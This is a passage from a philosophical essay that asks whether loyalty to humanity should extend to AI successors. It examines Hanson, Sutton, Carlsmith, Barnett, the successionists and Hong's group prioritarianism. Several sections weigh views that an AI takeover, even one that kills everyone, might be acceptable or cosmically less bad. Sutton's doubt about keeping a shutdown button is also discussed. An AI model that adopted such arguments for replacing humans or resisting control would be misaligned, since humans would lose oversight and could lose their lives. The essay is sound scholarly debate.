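The two could therefore disagree about policy. Suppose a government can lower the chance of such an AI by one percentage point, but only by taking money from public health, which raises by three points the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone. By the impartial person's valuation, the policy saves 0.01V and loses 0.009V, so she accepts it, although it makes human extinction more likely overall. By the partial person's valuation, it saves 0.012V and loses 0.015V, so she refuses. People alive today would have their own reason to oppose the policy, because it makes it more likely that they will all be killed.

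An expanding AI also undermines Tabarrok's case for bolder gambles. Tabarrok expects AI to look more attractive once we know that aliens could replace us, because it might either destroy us or bring about a wonderful future. But if the technology in the earlier gamble is an AI that would expand after killing us, aliens would not make up any of the lost value. The gamble is then worth 0.9V on average again, and caution is the better choice.

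All this assumes that the AI expands and can keep the territory it takes. Aliens might overpower it or trade with it, and an AI disaster could kill everyone and leave nothing capable of settling space. If there is a 50% chance that the AI would shut the aliens out, the impartial loss falls from V to 0.65V. If hardly any aliens would have come anyway, the AI disaster and the asteroid are almost equally bad.

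The result also depends on the AI creating nothing of value. If its civilization were as good as ours would have been, the impartial person would count no loss beyond the deaths of those it killed, but the partial person would still count a loss of 0.2V unless she regarded the AIs as humanity's descendants.

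## Whether AI successors are more like aliens or like children

An AI successor is an AI, or a civilization of AIs, that takes over the leading role humans now have. We can add a third future to the test case to see whether loyalty to humanity extends to such a civilization. The last human generation again freely decides to have no children, but this time human-built AIs settle the region. The AIs are persons, and a trillion of them have lives worth 10 units each.

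No one knows whether any existing AI has experiences. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the AI company Anthropic calls the moral status of its AI, Claude, "deeply uncertain". The third future assumes that the AI successors do have experiences, just as the test case assumed that the aliens are conscious, despite Soares's doubt about this.

An impartialist is indifferent between all three futures. For anyone else, much depends on what she compares the AIs to. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists several models for relations between humans and a superintelligent AI, including parents and children, humans and animals, humans and aliens, and ordinary and enhanced humans. A partial chooser's reason for preferring humans to aliens already commits her to a model, so she can't simply pick the one she likes best. The table shows what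 each possible reason implies.

| Ground of partiality | Human descendants | Aliens | AI successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic descent | yes | no | no, unless culture counts as a kind of gene |
| Shared biological history | yes | no | disputed: they didn't live through it, but they learned from what it produced |
| Shared culture | at first, but it may fade | no, unless they adopt ours | at first, though they may know it without belonging to it |
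| Created and raised by us | the next generation only | no | we create the first ones; whether we raise them is disputed |
| Shared values | probably at first, but they may drift | unknown | disputed |

### Hanson's argument that AIs are descendants

Robin Hanson, who also worked on the model of grabby aliens, disputes the first row. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he argues that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants" and not competing aliens. Combined with the definition he gives in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, his argument runs roughly as follows:

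1. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are the similar things it causes to exist later, which tend to cause more of the same.
2. DNA is only one way to pass on similarities. For at least ten thousand years, humans have passed on most of what shapes their behaviour through culture.
3. We are giving AIs our culture, including laughter, friendship, law and markets, and they will pass it on to the AIs they build.
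4. AIs are therefore our descendants.
5. Evolved creatures are wary of rivals who exist alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even very different ones.
6. Fighting AIs because they are strange is therefore an evolutionary mistake.

Hanson compares AIs to people who might one day live in space. He thinks it would be a mistake to want to keep everyone on Earth on the grounds that the space people would eventually outnumber us and might even kill us, because as long as nobody lives in space, future space people are our descendants just as much as future Earth people are. He allows an exception for anyone who expects her own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. With AI, this exception seems to cover nearly everybody. Anyone's grandchildren might move to Mars, but nobody's will become AIs unless people find a way to turn themselves into software.

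The definition in the first step is very broad, as Hanson admits. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, they count as your descendants, though not very valuable ones, since they soon stop. A novelist's descendants include her novels and the authors who imitate them. Nobody owes loyalty to a pebble, so being a descendant in this sense can't be enough to make something worth caring about, though the definition may be useful in a theory of selection.

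Hanson says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, need our support more, do less harm to our other descendants and are more likely to spread widely. He thinks advanced AIs will do well by these criteria, but an AI civilization that pushed our biological descendants aside would do badly on harm to other descendants. The criteria also make a descendant's worth depend largely on how far it extends our influence on the universe, which many people who want grandchildren don't care about. One reader replied that Hanson never argues for *caring* about AI descendants. Many people care about their biological descendants, but calling AIs "descendants" gives them no reason to extend that concern to AIs.

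The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that Hanson confuses two kinds of inheritance. AIs will inherit our memes, the ideas and habits that people copy from one another, but not our DNA. On this view, people who oppose replacement by AI aren't making an evolutionary mistake, because the lineage of our DNA really is competing with the lineage of our culture. This is a good answer to Hanson's biology, but it doesn't settle which lineage people should favour. They aren't obliged to favour their DNA, and those who use contraception already put other aims ahead of spreading it.

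The last two steps have the same problem, because what natural selection favours isn't a guide to what is right. It favours a man who tricks forty women into having his children over a couple who adopt a stranger's baby instead of having their own. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson says we should distrust our intuitions against AI, partly because they probably come from instincts that evolved for dealing with rival factions. But our indulgence towards descendants evolved too, so by his own reasoning it is open to the same objection.

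Hanson's third step holds despite these objections. If AIs inherit human culture, anyone loyal to that culture has a reason to favour them over aliens, whether or not "descendant" is the right word for them.

### Heirs to human history

Pugh and colleagues base loyalty to humanity on the history that gave humans the capacities of persons. Aliens have no part in that history. AIs are a harder case, because many of them learn language from text that humans wrote. They didn't live through that history, but neither did people alive today, who inherit its results by birth. AIs would inherit those results through training.

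A defender of loyalty to humans who counts only biological inheritance is relying on ancestry alone, which implies that we should favour our closer relatives over the rest of humanity. If she also counts other kinds of inheritance, her loyalty extends at least partly to AIs.

AIs might also come to resemble us by going through something like natural selection. *The selfish machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that AIs needn't have a survival instinct, because they didn't evolve, with the argument of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, that natural selection will act on AIs too. This disagreement matters for predicting how AIs will behave. But even if Hendrycks is right, having a history similar to ours isn't the same as sharing it, since the aliens also evolved and aren't our relatives.

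AIs resemble children most in their culture. Anthropic writes that Claude emerged mainly from "a vast wealth of human experience" and may be humanlike in many ways. It also writes that Claude isn't human, can lack lasting memory, and can run as many copies at once.

Someone can know a culture thoroughly without belonging to it. A Russian who discovered that a man was a foreign spy would not feel that they shared a homeland, even if the spy spoke perfect Russian and knew Pushkin by heart. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a similar worry using the film *Grizzly Man*, about an activist who spent thirteen summers among wild bears before one killed and ate him. A man who helped to clean up the site said the activist had behaved as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Carlsmith points out that AIs will be wearing human costumes, since people train them to seem human and they may have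 incentives to seem more like our kin than they are.

But not every AI has to be like the spy. If a civilization of AIs still argued about Pushkin when there were no humans left to impress, it would be hard to call their interest a disguise. A chooser whose loyalty is to human culture might then have to prefer these AIs to some human descendants, such as the children of Crocker's kidnapped families, who have our DNA but grow up without any knowledge of human culture. She may accept this result, but then she is no longer defending loyalty to the species.

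It is unclear how long the tie between us and our AIs would last. Hanson expects AIs' values and styles of thought to drift along with ours while AIs are a minority of the economy, and later to drift with less human influence. But he still expects our AIs to remain as different from an alien civilization's AIs as we are from those aliens. That is a bold forecast, and he gives little evidence for it except that early AIs will inherit a good deal from us. An early resemblance matters less the more both sides change, as with values that change at random.

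### Sutton's comparison with children

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, thinks AIs are more like children than like other inventions. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether you would want a button that could turn your child off if it did the wrong thing. He says much of the discussion about AI assumes we want this kind of control.

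Such a button would appall most parents. But they don't need one, because a small child can't do much damage and the police can stop a grown child who becomes violent. If a ten-year-old could disable every power station in the country, his parents would still love him, but they would watch him much more closely. So even if AIs are like our children, that doesn't settle how much control we should have over them.

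Sutton also said it might be acceptable for AIs to wipe out humanity if we were holding the universe back. That argument has nothing to do with family. A mother who favours her son doesn't do so because he makes the universe better, and she needn't agree to die because he is more interesting than she is. Sutton combines a partial reason for welcoming AIs, that they are ours, with an impartial one, that they may be better than us. The impartial reason would apply just as well to superior aliens.

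In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton says we can choose whether to call AIs our offspring and be proud of them, or to say they aren't us and be horrified. Choice does matter here, since adoptive parents make a child theirs partly by choosing to. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* imagines someone who admires her own AI, a compassionate and poetic "Claude 17", so much that she lets it continue as her descendant instead of having children. She might well have a reason to favour that AI. But her neighbours haven't adopted it, and they could adopt an alien by the same sort of decision. If choosing is enough to make something our child, AIs have no better claim to be our children than anyone else does.

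Patel replies that even counting AIs as part of humanity wouldn't make him comfortable handing power to them. The Nazis were human, and we would worry if we learned that the next generation would be Nazis. He suggests that we treat AIs as good parents treat children, by giving them sound values such as honesty without planning their lives. His reply helps separate the question of whether a successor is ours from the question of whether it will behave decently.

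Creating someone brings obligations. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) imagine that you build a robot with human-level intelligence and emotions, which costs $10 a month to maintain. After two years, you decide to stop maintaining it and spend the money on a magazine subscription. You tell the robot it has nothing to resent, since it owes you its life. They compare you to parents who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday to afford a boat. They conclude that we would probably owe such AIs *more* than we owe human strangers, because we would be responsible for their existence and for much of their character. In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) compare the obligations of creators of artificial life to those of a parent to a child or an owner to a pet.

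These arguments support looking after the AIs we make, but they don't show that we should prefer a future with a trillion more of them. Parents owe their daughter a great deal, but they don't owe it to her to have more children. However, if the AIs already exist when the last human generation makes its decision, they have interests in what happens next, while the aliens, who don't exist yet, have none.

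It is also doubtful that we *raise* AIs. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary company, OpenMind, that creates an AI called Emma because she will be useful, not because anyone plans to love her. The company can foresee that making her safe will harm her and mostly benefit other people, and it may have to create and destroy many earlier versions of her. Anthropic likens its position to a parent's but says the two are "quite different", because it has much more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and it has a commercial incentive.

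None of this reduces what creators owe their creations. A man who fathered children to work in his mine would owe them more than most fathers owe their children, because he would at least owe them an apology. But loyalty to family rests on the life that parents and children share, and he couldn't appeal to a shared life. The tie also weakens over time, whether our successors are AIs or humans. Sutton expects AIs to design further AIs, so we would have made only the first of them, just as we will bring up only the first generation of our descendants.

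### When it is fair to fear a different mind

Hanson thinks that people who worry about AI are often showing a prejudice, which he calls "othering" the AIs. In Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the charge has three steps:

1. People worried about AI fear future AIs more than future humans. They think AIs are likelier to murder everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and likelier to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
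2. Neither of these beliefs is true.
3. The greater fear of AIs is therefore an arbitrary partiality towards our own group.

Hanson supports the charge by observing that people who worry about AI tend to expect AIs to be more selfish, more deceptive and more like one another than he does, and humans to stay closer to some unchanging core. He takes this pattern as a sign of partiality, since people who favour their own race or sex also tend to think worse of outsiders. But he grants that causation can run both ways, and someone who had looked at the evidence and found AIs dangerous would hold much the same views.

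Carlsmith therefore focuses on the second step, for which Hanson has two arguments. The first is that AIs will be more like us than people worried about AI expect, because we will build them to fit into human jobs, and laws and incentives will restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into our economy will share our values. He also doubts that laws protecting humans would still hold once AIs had most of the hard power.

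Hanson's second argument is that future humans will be *less* like us than people worried about AI expect. Human values have changed enormously, and he thinks reason played only a modest part. Carlsmith takes this argument more seriously, but if it is right, it gives us reason to worry about future humans too, not to relax about AIs. Hanson often asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have, and that beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad we hadn't stopped them. A better question is whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection. Aristotle might be, after hearing the arguments against slavery. But Hanson can't say so, because he denies that reason did much to change human values.

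Carlsmith also doesn't accept that fear of a different mind is always prejudice. If your neighbour Bob likes to murder people, it isn't bigoted to keep your children away from him. We also have to draw moral lines somewhere, as we do when we say that a person may own a laptop but not a slave, or that a talking toy shouldn't vote. He still warns that people have often thought others were murderous when they were only different. He finds parts of Hanson's critique implausible, but thinks it points to a real discomfort about controlling what future minds will value.

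A chooser can test her fear by imagining human colonists who are as powerful as the AIs and whose intentions she knows as little about. If she would fear them too, her fear comes from their power and her ignorance of their intentions, not from bias. If she would trust the colonists on the same evidence, she fears the AIs for being AIs. Another likely sign of bias, according to a comment on Carlsmith's essay, is assuming that AIs will all be on the same side. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't, because few of them think of clever people as their side.

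The last row of the table is therefore disputed, for good reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that advanced AIs will probably have alien motivations, with disastrous results. Carlsmith is less worried, and explains in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that we don't need to build AIs whose long-term goals we would be happy to see them pursue without limit. That is reassuring for AIs that work for us, but much less so for successors, because their goals would shape the future.

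It is also unclear which human values AIs should share. Lawfare notes that Claude's users around the world hold radically different values. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. So sharing our values might make a successor more like our children without making it better.

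### AIs with our books or aliens with our lives

The grounds for favouring one successor over another can conflict sharply. Suppose there can be no human descendants, and someone must choose between AIs and aliens. The AIs stage *Hamlet* and know every surviving love letter. They have no parents, copy themselves when there is work to do, and use backups to restore anyone who has an accident. The aliens have never heard of us, but they are born helpless, quarrel with their brothers, bury their dead, and know that they will die too. Each civilization has a trillion lives worth 10 units each, and values we would endorse.

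Neither the aliens nor the AIs are genetically descended from us, and their values are equally good. The AIs share our culture, we made the first of them, and their capacities came from our history. The grounds in the table therefore favour the AIs much more strongly, but many people would probably feel closer to the aliens.

One explanation is that the aliens are easier to imagine. In an essay excerpted in Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggests that an intelligent alien from a social species might well feel loyalty to its group and resent free riders, whereas an AI's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom was writing before people had AIs that learned to talk from human books, and the AIs here are nothing like the one he imagined. But they may never have occasion to feel some of what those books describe.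 Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that if a being splits into five copies and one dies ten minutes later, this is less of a tragedy than the death of someone unique. An AI from a civilization of copies might admire an elegy for a drowned child without ever having lost anyone, while an alien mother might recognize the grief in it once it was translated.

But resembling someone isn't the same as being related to them. A widow may find that a stranger who is also widowed understands her better than her own sister does, but that doesn't make the stranger her sister. Partiality favours the AIs if it rests on a shared past, but the aliens if it rests on a shared situation, as Kolodny thinks solidarity sometimes can. Suppose the chooser favours the aliens because they, like her, are born, grieve and die. The aliens in the original test case may have done so too, so this can't have been her reason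 for preferring humans to them.

If the aliens found our libraries after we were gone and grew as fond of *Hamlet* as the AIs are, both civilizations would carry on our culture. The AIs' main remaining advantage would be that humans built their ancestors. Someone who has worked on AI all her life might care a great deal about that, but for everybody else it seems about as strong a reason as the sperm donor's hope that the clinic will use his sample.

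## Whether opposing replacement by AI is speciesist

At Elon Musk's forty-fourth birthday party, in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. According to a report quoted by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, Musk answered, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." Musk has often retold the story, including to a jury in April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Fortune (2026) noted that he traced the whole story of OpenAI to that insult.

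It isn't clear how far Page's view went. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports Musk's testimony that Page thought it would be fine for AI to wipe out all humans so long as AI survived. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* cites a book by the physicist Max Tegmark that gives a milder version, in which Page argues that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Someone could hold the milder view and still be horrified by the killing of humans.

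Musk's remark was also milder than the insult implies. In an interview published in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he says he told Page that the future must still include humans, not just machine consciousness. A person can want humans to survive without ranking them above AIs, just as a Dane can hope that Denmark survives without thinking that Danes matter more than Swedes. Musk then asked Page which team he was on, which is nearly the question that ends Williams's essay.

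### Who wants a successor

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for suitable AIs to replace humanity. In September 2025, some of its supporters met at the New York Academy of Sciences for a symposium on building a "Worthy Successor". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. The organiser, AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He thinks that if AI can carry the flame much further, and feel kinds of bliss we can't imagine, we should consider letting it.

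A researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that he was "okay with" humans not surviving, because the AIs had been trained on human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. His reason is partial to humanity, since it depends on the AIs being heirs to human culture, whereas Faggella's is impartial and would support replacement by aliens just as much.

Not everyone who expects AI to take over is a successionist. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a big AI lab who foresees a benevolent AI ruling humanity permanently. The employee says this isn't his preferred outcome but is better than everyone dying. The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label hides a larger group of people who also want posthumans to take over from our species, but want to become those posthumans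 themselves, for instance by uploading their minds.

It is now hard to tell whether Musk opposes replacement by AI. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a new take on one of his old warnings. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. But in the December interview that Huxiu translated, Musk says that humans shouldn't leave the stage, and that digital intelligence will need them as a safeguard because nobody knows how robust it is.

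Faggella's impartial reason worries Dan Hendrycks most. Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a cosmos full of blissful AIs. Matthew Barnett agrees that utilitarianism gives humans no special place, but he thinks that many longtermists who want to delay AI are less impartial than they suppose.

### Barnett's argument

The longtermist case for delay says that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of the future. Even a small reduction in its probability is therefore worth a long delay in building advanced AI. Barnett objects roughly as follows:

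1. An asteroid that killed everyone, and left nothing that could rebuild, would end civilization and with it nearly all future value.
2. If AIs took over, even by killing everyone, they would probably carry civilization on, and their lives might be as valuable as ours would have been.
3. An impartial utilitarian counts that value whoever has it.
4. By utilitarian standards, an AI takeover is therefore far less bad than the asteroid, unless we have good reason to expect much less value in the AIs' lives.
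5. People who treat the two disasters as equally bad seldom give such a reason.
6. Their view therefore seems to rest on valuing the human species as a category.

Barnett compares an AI takeover to the way each human generation dies and leaves the world to the next. The comparison leaves out that parents normally die of old age and are not killed by their children. But his argument doesn't need the comparison, since he grants that the killing would be an unimaginable tragedy for the eight billion people alive, though not a loss on a cosmic scale.

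Barnett separates loyalty to living people from loyalty to the species, and the two can justify opposite policies. Someone loyal to living people wants AI not to kill them, but also wants them to live long enough to benefit from medicines that advanced AI might discover. Barnett suggests that a ten-year delay might lead to about a billion deaths. If we count only deaths, the delay must lower the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by at least 12.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. A billion looks high, because about 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in ten years, and medicine wouldn't save them all. With 600 million deaths, the threshold falls to 7.5 points. Someone who also gives great weight to the survival of the species would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

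### Whether an AI civilization would be worth as much

Barnett's fourth premise allows an exception, and his critics have tried to use it. The most obvious way is to deny that AIs would feel anything. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* responds to the philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who suggest preparing AI successors in case a pandemic or climate disaster wipes us out. It suggests that few of us would want extra years of life as sleepwalkers, even if we wrote brilliant novels in our sleep that nobody would ever consciously read, and that a civilization of unconscious AIs would likewise be no good to anyone, even if it made great progress in science.

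Barnett finds it hard to believe that AIs as complex as we are would have no inner life. He appeals to functionalism, the theory that a mind depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. But functionalism implies only that *some* possible machines are conscious, and we would still need to know whether a particular AI works in the right way. Alexander thinks the erasure of consciousness might be a total loss. If we are lucky, he thinks, anything clever enough to replace us is bound to be conscious, but it may be that only a few kinds of information processing produce experience.

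He would also be more willing to accept AI successors if they were clearly distinct individuals and not one hive mind, and he hopes they would care about art, philosophy and science for their own sake. He worries that music may be a by-product of how human brains work, so an AI optimised for a single goal might have none. None of these conditions requires human ancestry, so aliens could meet them all and some of our own descendants might not.

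Other critics say that AIs probably won't care about what we care about, so their future would be worse by our standards. Barnett answers that an AI civilization could turn out better or worse, and that we know so little about which that we should suspend judgement. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments to see how parochial they sound. The warning is fair, but it isn't parochial for a North American to expect a country of torturers to have bad values.

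The uncertainty also doesn't look symmetrical. If there is a 40% chance that AIs feel nothing, their future matches ours on average only if it would be about 1.67 times as good as ours in the other 60% of cases. And the AIs that Barnett's second premise describes have just killed everyone, which is some evidence about their characters, though not conclusive, since people who wiped out their neighbours have sometimes been kind to one another.

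But the asymmetry can also favour the AIs. If they could turn the same resources into a thousand times as much welfare as we can, then even a 1% chance that they feel anything would make their future ten times as good as ours in expected value. A utilitarian who accepts this reasoning can't dismiss AI successors merely by doubting that they are conscious.

She could still ask for a pause. One critic points out that even someone who would welcome AI successors has reason to take time to learn how to make them cooperative and honest, and how to start them off in peaceful circumstances. Barnett doubts that people would use the time well, and he fears the surveillance and coercion that enforcing a pause might require. These are serious concerns, but the disagreement is now about what governments would do with a delay, and a person can take either side without favouring humans.

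There is also some evidence that people who fear AI aren't generally prejudiced against digital minds. The EA Survey, a poll of effective altruists, asked whether most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings. Among all respondents, 22.2% agreed and about 47% disagreed. Among those who called AI risk a top priority, 36.6% agreed and 29.6% disagreed. This makes simple bias against AIs a less likely explanation of their fears, but it doesn't refute Barnett, since a person can believe digital minds have value and forget this when thinking about extinction.

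### Admitting the preference

Some of Barnett's critics accept the charge of speciesism. One says that human civilization matters more to him morally than an AI civilization that had killed everyone. Barnett replies that this preference is coherent but isn't utilitarian. He is right, so his argument works mainly against people who claim to be impartial.

However, open loyalty has to be very strong to have the effect that Barnett attributes to it. Suppose the AI civilization would be as good as ours, and a loyal person gives human welfare *w* times its ordinary weight. Leaving the deaths aside, she regards the loss from the takeover as 1 − 1/*w* times as bad as the loss from the asteroid. If *w* is 1.05, the takeover is about 5% as bad. If *w* is 1.5, it is a third as bad. For it to be 90% as bad, *w* would have to be 10. Defenders of partiality towards humans generally don't claim that human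 welfare deserves anywhere near that much extra weight, so anyone who thinks the two disasters are almost equally bad must be relying mainly on doubts about the AIs.

### Panickssery's family

Nina Panickssery, who often argues against successionism, agrees that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She says she opposes replacement because of "a preference toward my own kind", which biology has hardwired into her. She prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and she wouldn't have them killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them.

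The example is persuasive, but it combines two objections to replacement. One is that killing or sterilising people is wrong, and the other is that she prefers her own family. The first doesn't depend on the second, because it would be just as wrong to kill or sterilise somebody else's family. To isolate the preference, we have to imagine that her relatives all freely decide to have no children, and that a kinder family moves into the house a century later. She might still be sorry, and she would be entitled to be, but her complaint would be much milder.

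Panickssery accepts very gradual improvement of humans if each generation endorses the next and comes from it, as in our evolution from apes. She rejects something more like chimpanzees raising llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She might even accept a fast computer simulation of her family's evolution whose final generation then came out to live in the world, but only if each generation in it lived a full life, because she values her children for themselves and not as a means of producing grandchildren. So she is loyal less to biology than to an unbroken line of people who consent to what comes next. Most AI successors would not continue such a line, but digital descendants of uploaded humans might.

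One critic has a good objection to defending the preference for humans as "hardwired". He says he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and he works very hard to ignore it. If biology justified the preference for humans, it would justify this one too. A defender answers that we can reject an instinct that sabotages our other aims and keep one that doesn't. The critic replies that favouring humans does conflict with other things he wants, such as more joy and a greater variety of minds.

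Panickssery can answer part of this objection by endorsing her preference on reflection, as most parents endorse their love for their children. Parents can know why natural selection produced that love and be glad that it did. Endorsement makes the preference hers in a way that a passing urge isn't, but it doesn't show that the preference is acceptable, because a thoughtful racist may endorse his preference too. Her case still depends on whether humanity is enough like a family, and the resemblance is weak.

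She doesn't ask others to share her attachment, and says it would be odd to tell you to prefer her family to yours. Instead, she expects people to agree that they have the right to prefer their own families, and to share a wish for the species to go on. People who share that wish have a common goal and can work for it together, whereas two parents who each favour their own child may have only a rule in common.

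### The right to want things without proof

An essay on the blog No Set Gauge defends people's broader right to have goals without a further reason, and to protect themselves and their lineage without justifying this in "objective" language. On this view, even if someone proves that another arrangement of your atoms would be better, you needn't apologise for refusing to be rearranged.

The essay prepares for this with a story in which a "Forest Successionist" offers to replace a forest's trees with greener plastic plants and its birds with drones. Each time you name something you like about real plants, he promises to supply more of it. He can't succeed, because nobody can list everything that makes a forest worth walking in, and whatever the list leaves out is lost. Successionists who want to maximise a single quantity have the same problem. The essay points out that, on one mathematical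 definition, maximising complexity would produce a universe of random noise, which nobody wants.

A reader replied that this shows only that plastic plants are a bad replacement. Centuries of logging have left many American forests with smaller trees and fewer species than they once had. The reader imagines a forest of enormous trees with walkways between them, peaches and walnuts, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. Most of us would be happy to see it replace scrubby woodland. So the forest story is a good reason to distrust people who think they can define value in one word, but it doesn't show that every possible successor would be worse. Someone choosing between a human-descended future and an equally good one also can't rely on the story, because we have stipulated that the other future lacks nothing.

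The same reader also objected to the right to pursue goals simply because one has them. If everyone has this right, an AI may have it too, and one of its goals might be to own every star it can reach. The founders of AI companies might also want to build that AI, and they would need no objective justification either. The right would then permit anyone with enough power to get rid of humanity, even though it was meant to protect humanity.

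The essay can avoid this result by making the right purely defensive. A farmer may refuse to sell the family farm without proving that he is the best person to run it, but this doesn't entitle him to take his neighbour's land. On the same principle, humans may keep what they have, and AIs that are persons may keep what comes to be theirs. Neither may seize the other's share, so an AI that appealed to this right would have to respect ours.

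But a defensive right can't prevent everything its supporters fear. AIs could end up running the world without violating anyone's property rights, if people gradually sold them land, worked for them and had fewer children. The farmer may keep his own farm, but the right doesn't let him stop everyone else in the valley from selling theirs. He would have to persuade them not to, or get enough of them to vote for a law against it.

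### Hong's share for humans

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, looks for a reason to preserve humanity that even people who care only about welfare could accept, so he can't appeal to loyalty, rights or tradition. He imagines AIs he calls "supers", short for Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's "super-beneficiaries". The resources that support one happy human could support ten supers, each with 100 times the human's welfare. So supers turn resources into welfare 1,000 times as efficiently as we do.

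Hong shows that almost every standard theory then implies that supers should replace us. Suppose that swapping one happy human for ten supers always makes the world better. If we swap one human after another, the world improves at each step, and we end with a world of only supers that is better than any mixture. Total and average welfare both rise at each step.

Prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, still favours the supers. One version adds up the square roots of everyone's welfare. A human with a welfare of 1 then contributes 1, while ten supers, each with a welfare of 100, together contribute 10 × √100 = 100. That is much less than their combined welfare of 1,000, but still 100 times the human's contribution.

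On strong person-affecting views, replacing humanity would not be better, because an outcome is better only if it is better for someone, and nobody benefits from being replaced by somebody else. But these views also give no grounds for calling the replacement worse. In their most consistent form, they imply that no two populations of different people can be ranked.

Hong's alternative applies the weighting to groups. We add up the welfare of all humans, do the same for all supers, and weight each *total* so that further welfare counts for less the more a group already has. If humans get *x* units of resources out of 100, the value of the outcome with a square-root weighting is

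√*x* + √(1,000 × (100 − *x*)).

The best value of *x* is about 0.1. If we replace the square root with a natural logarithm, which favours the worse-off group more strongly, the best division is half each.

| Share for humans | Total welfare | Value with square roots | Value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 316.23 | minus infinity |
| 0.1% | 99,900.1 | 316.39 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 50,050 | 230.68 | 14.7 |
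| 100% | 100 | 10 | minus infinity |

The theory doesn't favour humans as such. The same formula applies to both groups, a super could accept it, and humans get a share in the division with supers only because they are the group with less. The theory would also require us to give things up for others. In one of Hong's examples, we can either save the last polar bears or build a shopping mall that would produce more total welfare, and he thinks building the mall would be worse.

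But the results in the table depend heavily on the weighting. With square roots, giving humanity nothing makes the outcome only 0.05% worse than the best division, so a tiny gain for the supers would outweigh our disappearance. With logarithms, leaving any group with no welfare is infinitely bad. Hong allows a group's past welfare to count, and since humans have already had some, our disappearance would then not be infinitely bad. He gives no independent reason to choose one function over another between these extremes.

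The theory also depends on what counts as a group. It becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group, and something like totalism if all of us are one group, and in both cases humans lose everything. Hong suggests that groups matter when belonging to them explains large differences in welfare, as it would with humans and supers. He grants that we must decide which groups matter partly by asking which divisions of resources seem right. So the theory shows how a welfarist could consistently want humanity to survive, but it won't convince a welfarist who doesn't already feel that humanity should.

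### What Hong's theory implies about aliens

If aliens and humans already exist together and use resources equally well, they should share them under Hong's theory. Ignoring past welfare, splitting 100 units equally yields √50 + √50, or about 14.1, whereas giving all 100 to either side yields √100, or 10. If the region had to go to one group, it should go to whichever had enjoyed less welfare so far, which might well be the aliens.

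In the test case, however, the aliens exist only if the chooser picks them. Hong holds that we can't rank outcomes that contain different groups. He adopts this principle because otherwise we might improve the world by splitting one group in two, for instance by mildly oppressing bald people until they counted as a separate group. The human-descended future contains only humans, while the alien future contains humans for another thousand years and then aliens. On his principle, then, neither future is better, and they aren't equally good either.

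This leaves the chooser free to prefer humans but gives her no reason to. It also allows too much, because the two futures would remain impossible to rank if each alien life contained 1,000 units of welfare, and even if every alien life were miserable. Hong admits a similar problem, that his principle doesn't imply that the world gets worse when people create a new group by oppressing it.

Applied to AI successors, the principle also implies that we have no reason to create supers, since a world with them isn't better than a world without them. But humanity already exists, so a future in which supers replace us contains the same two groups as one in which we share. The theory can therefore compare those futures, and it ranks replacement lower, so anyone who builds supers should leave room for us.

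### Refusing, resisting and mistreating

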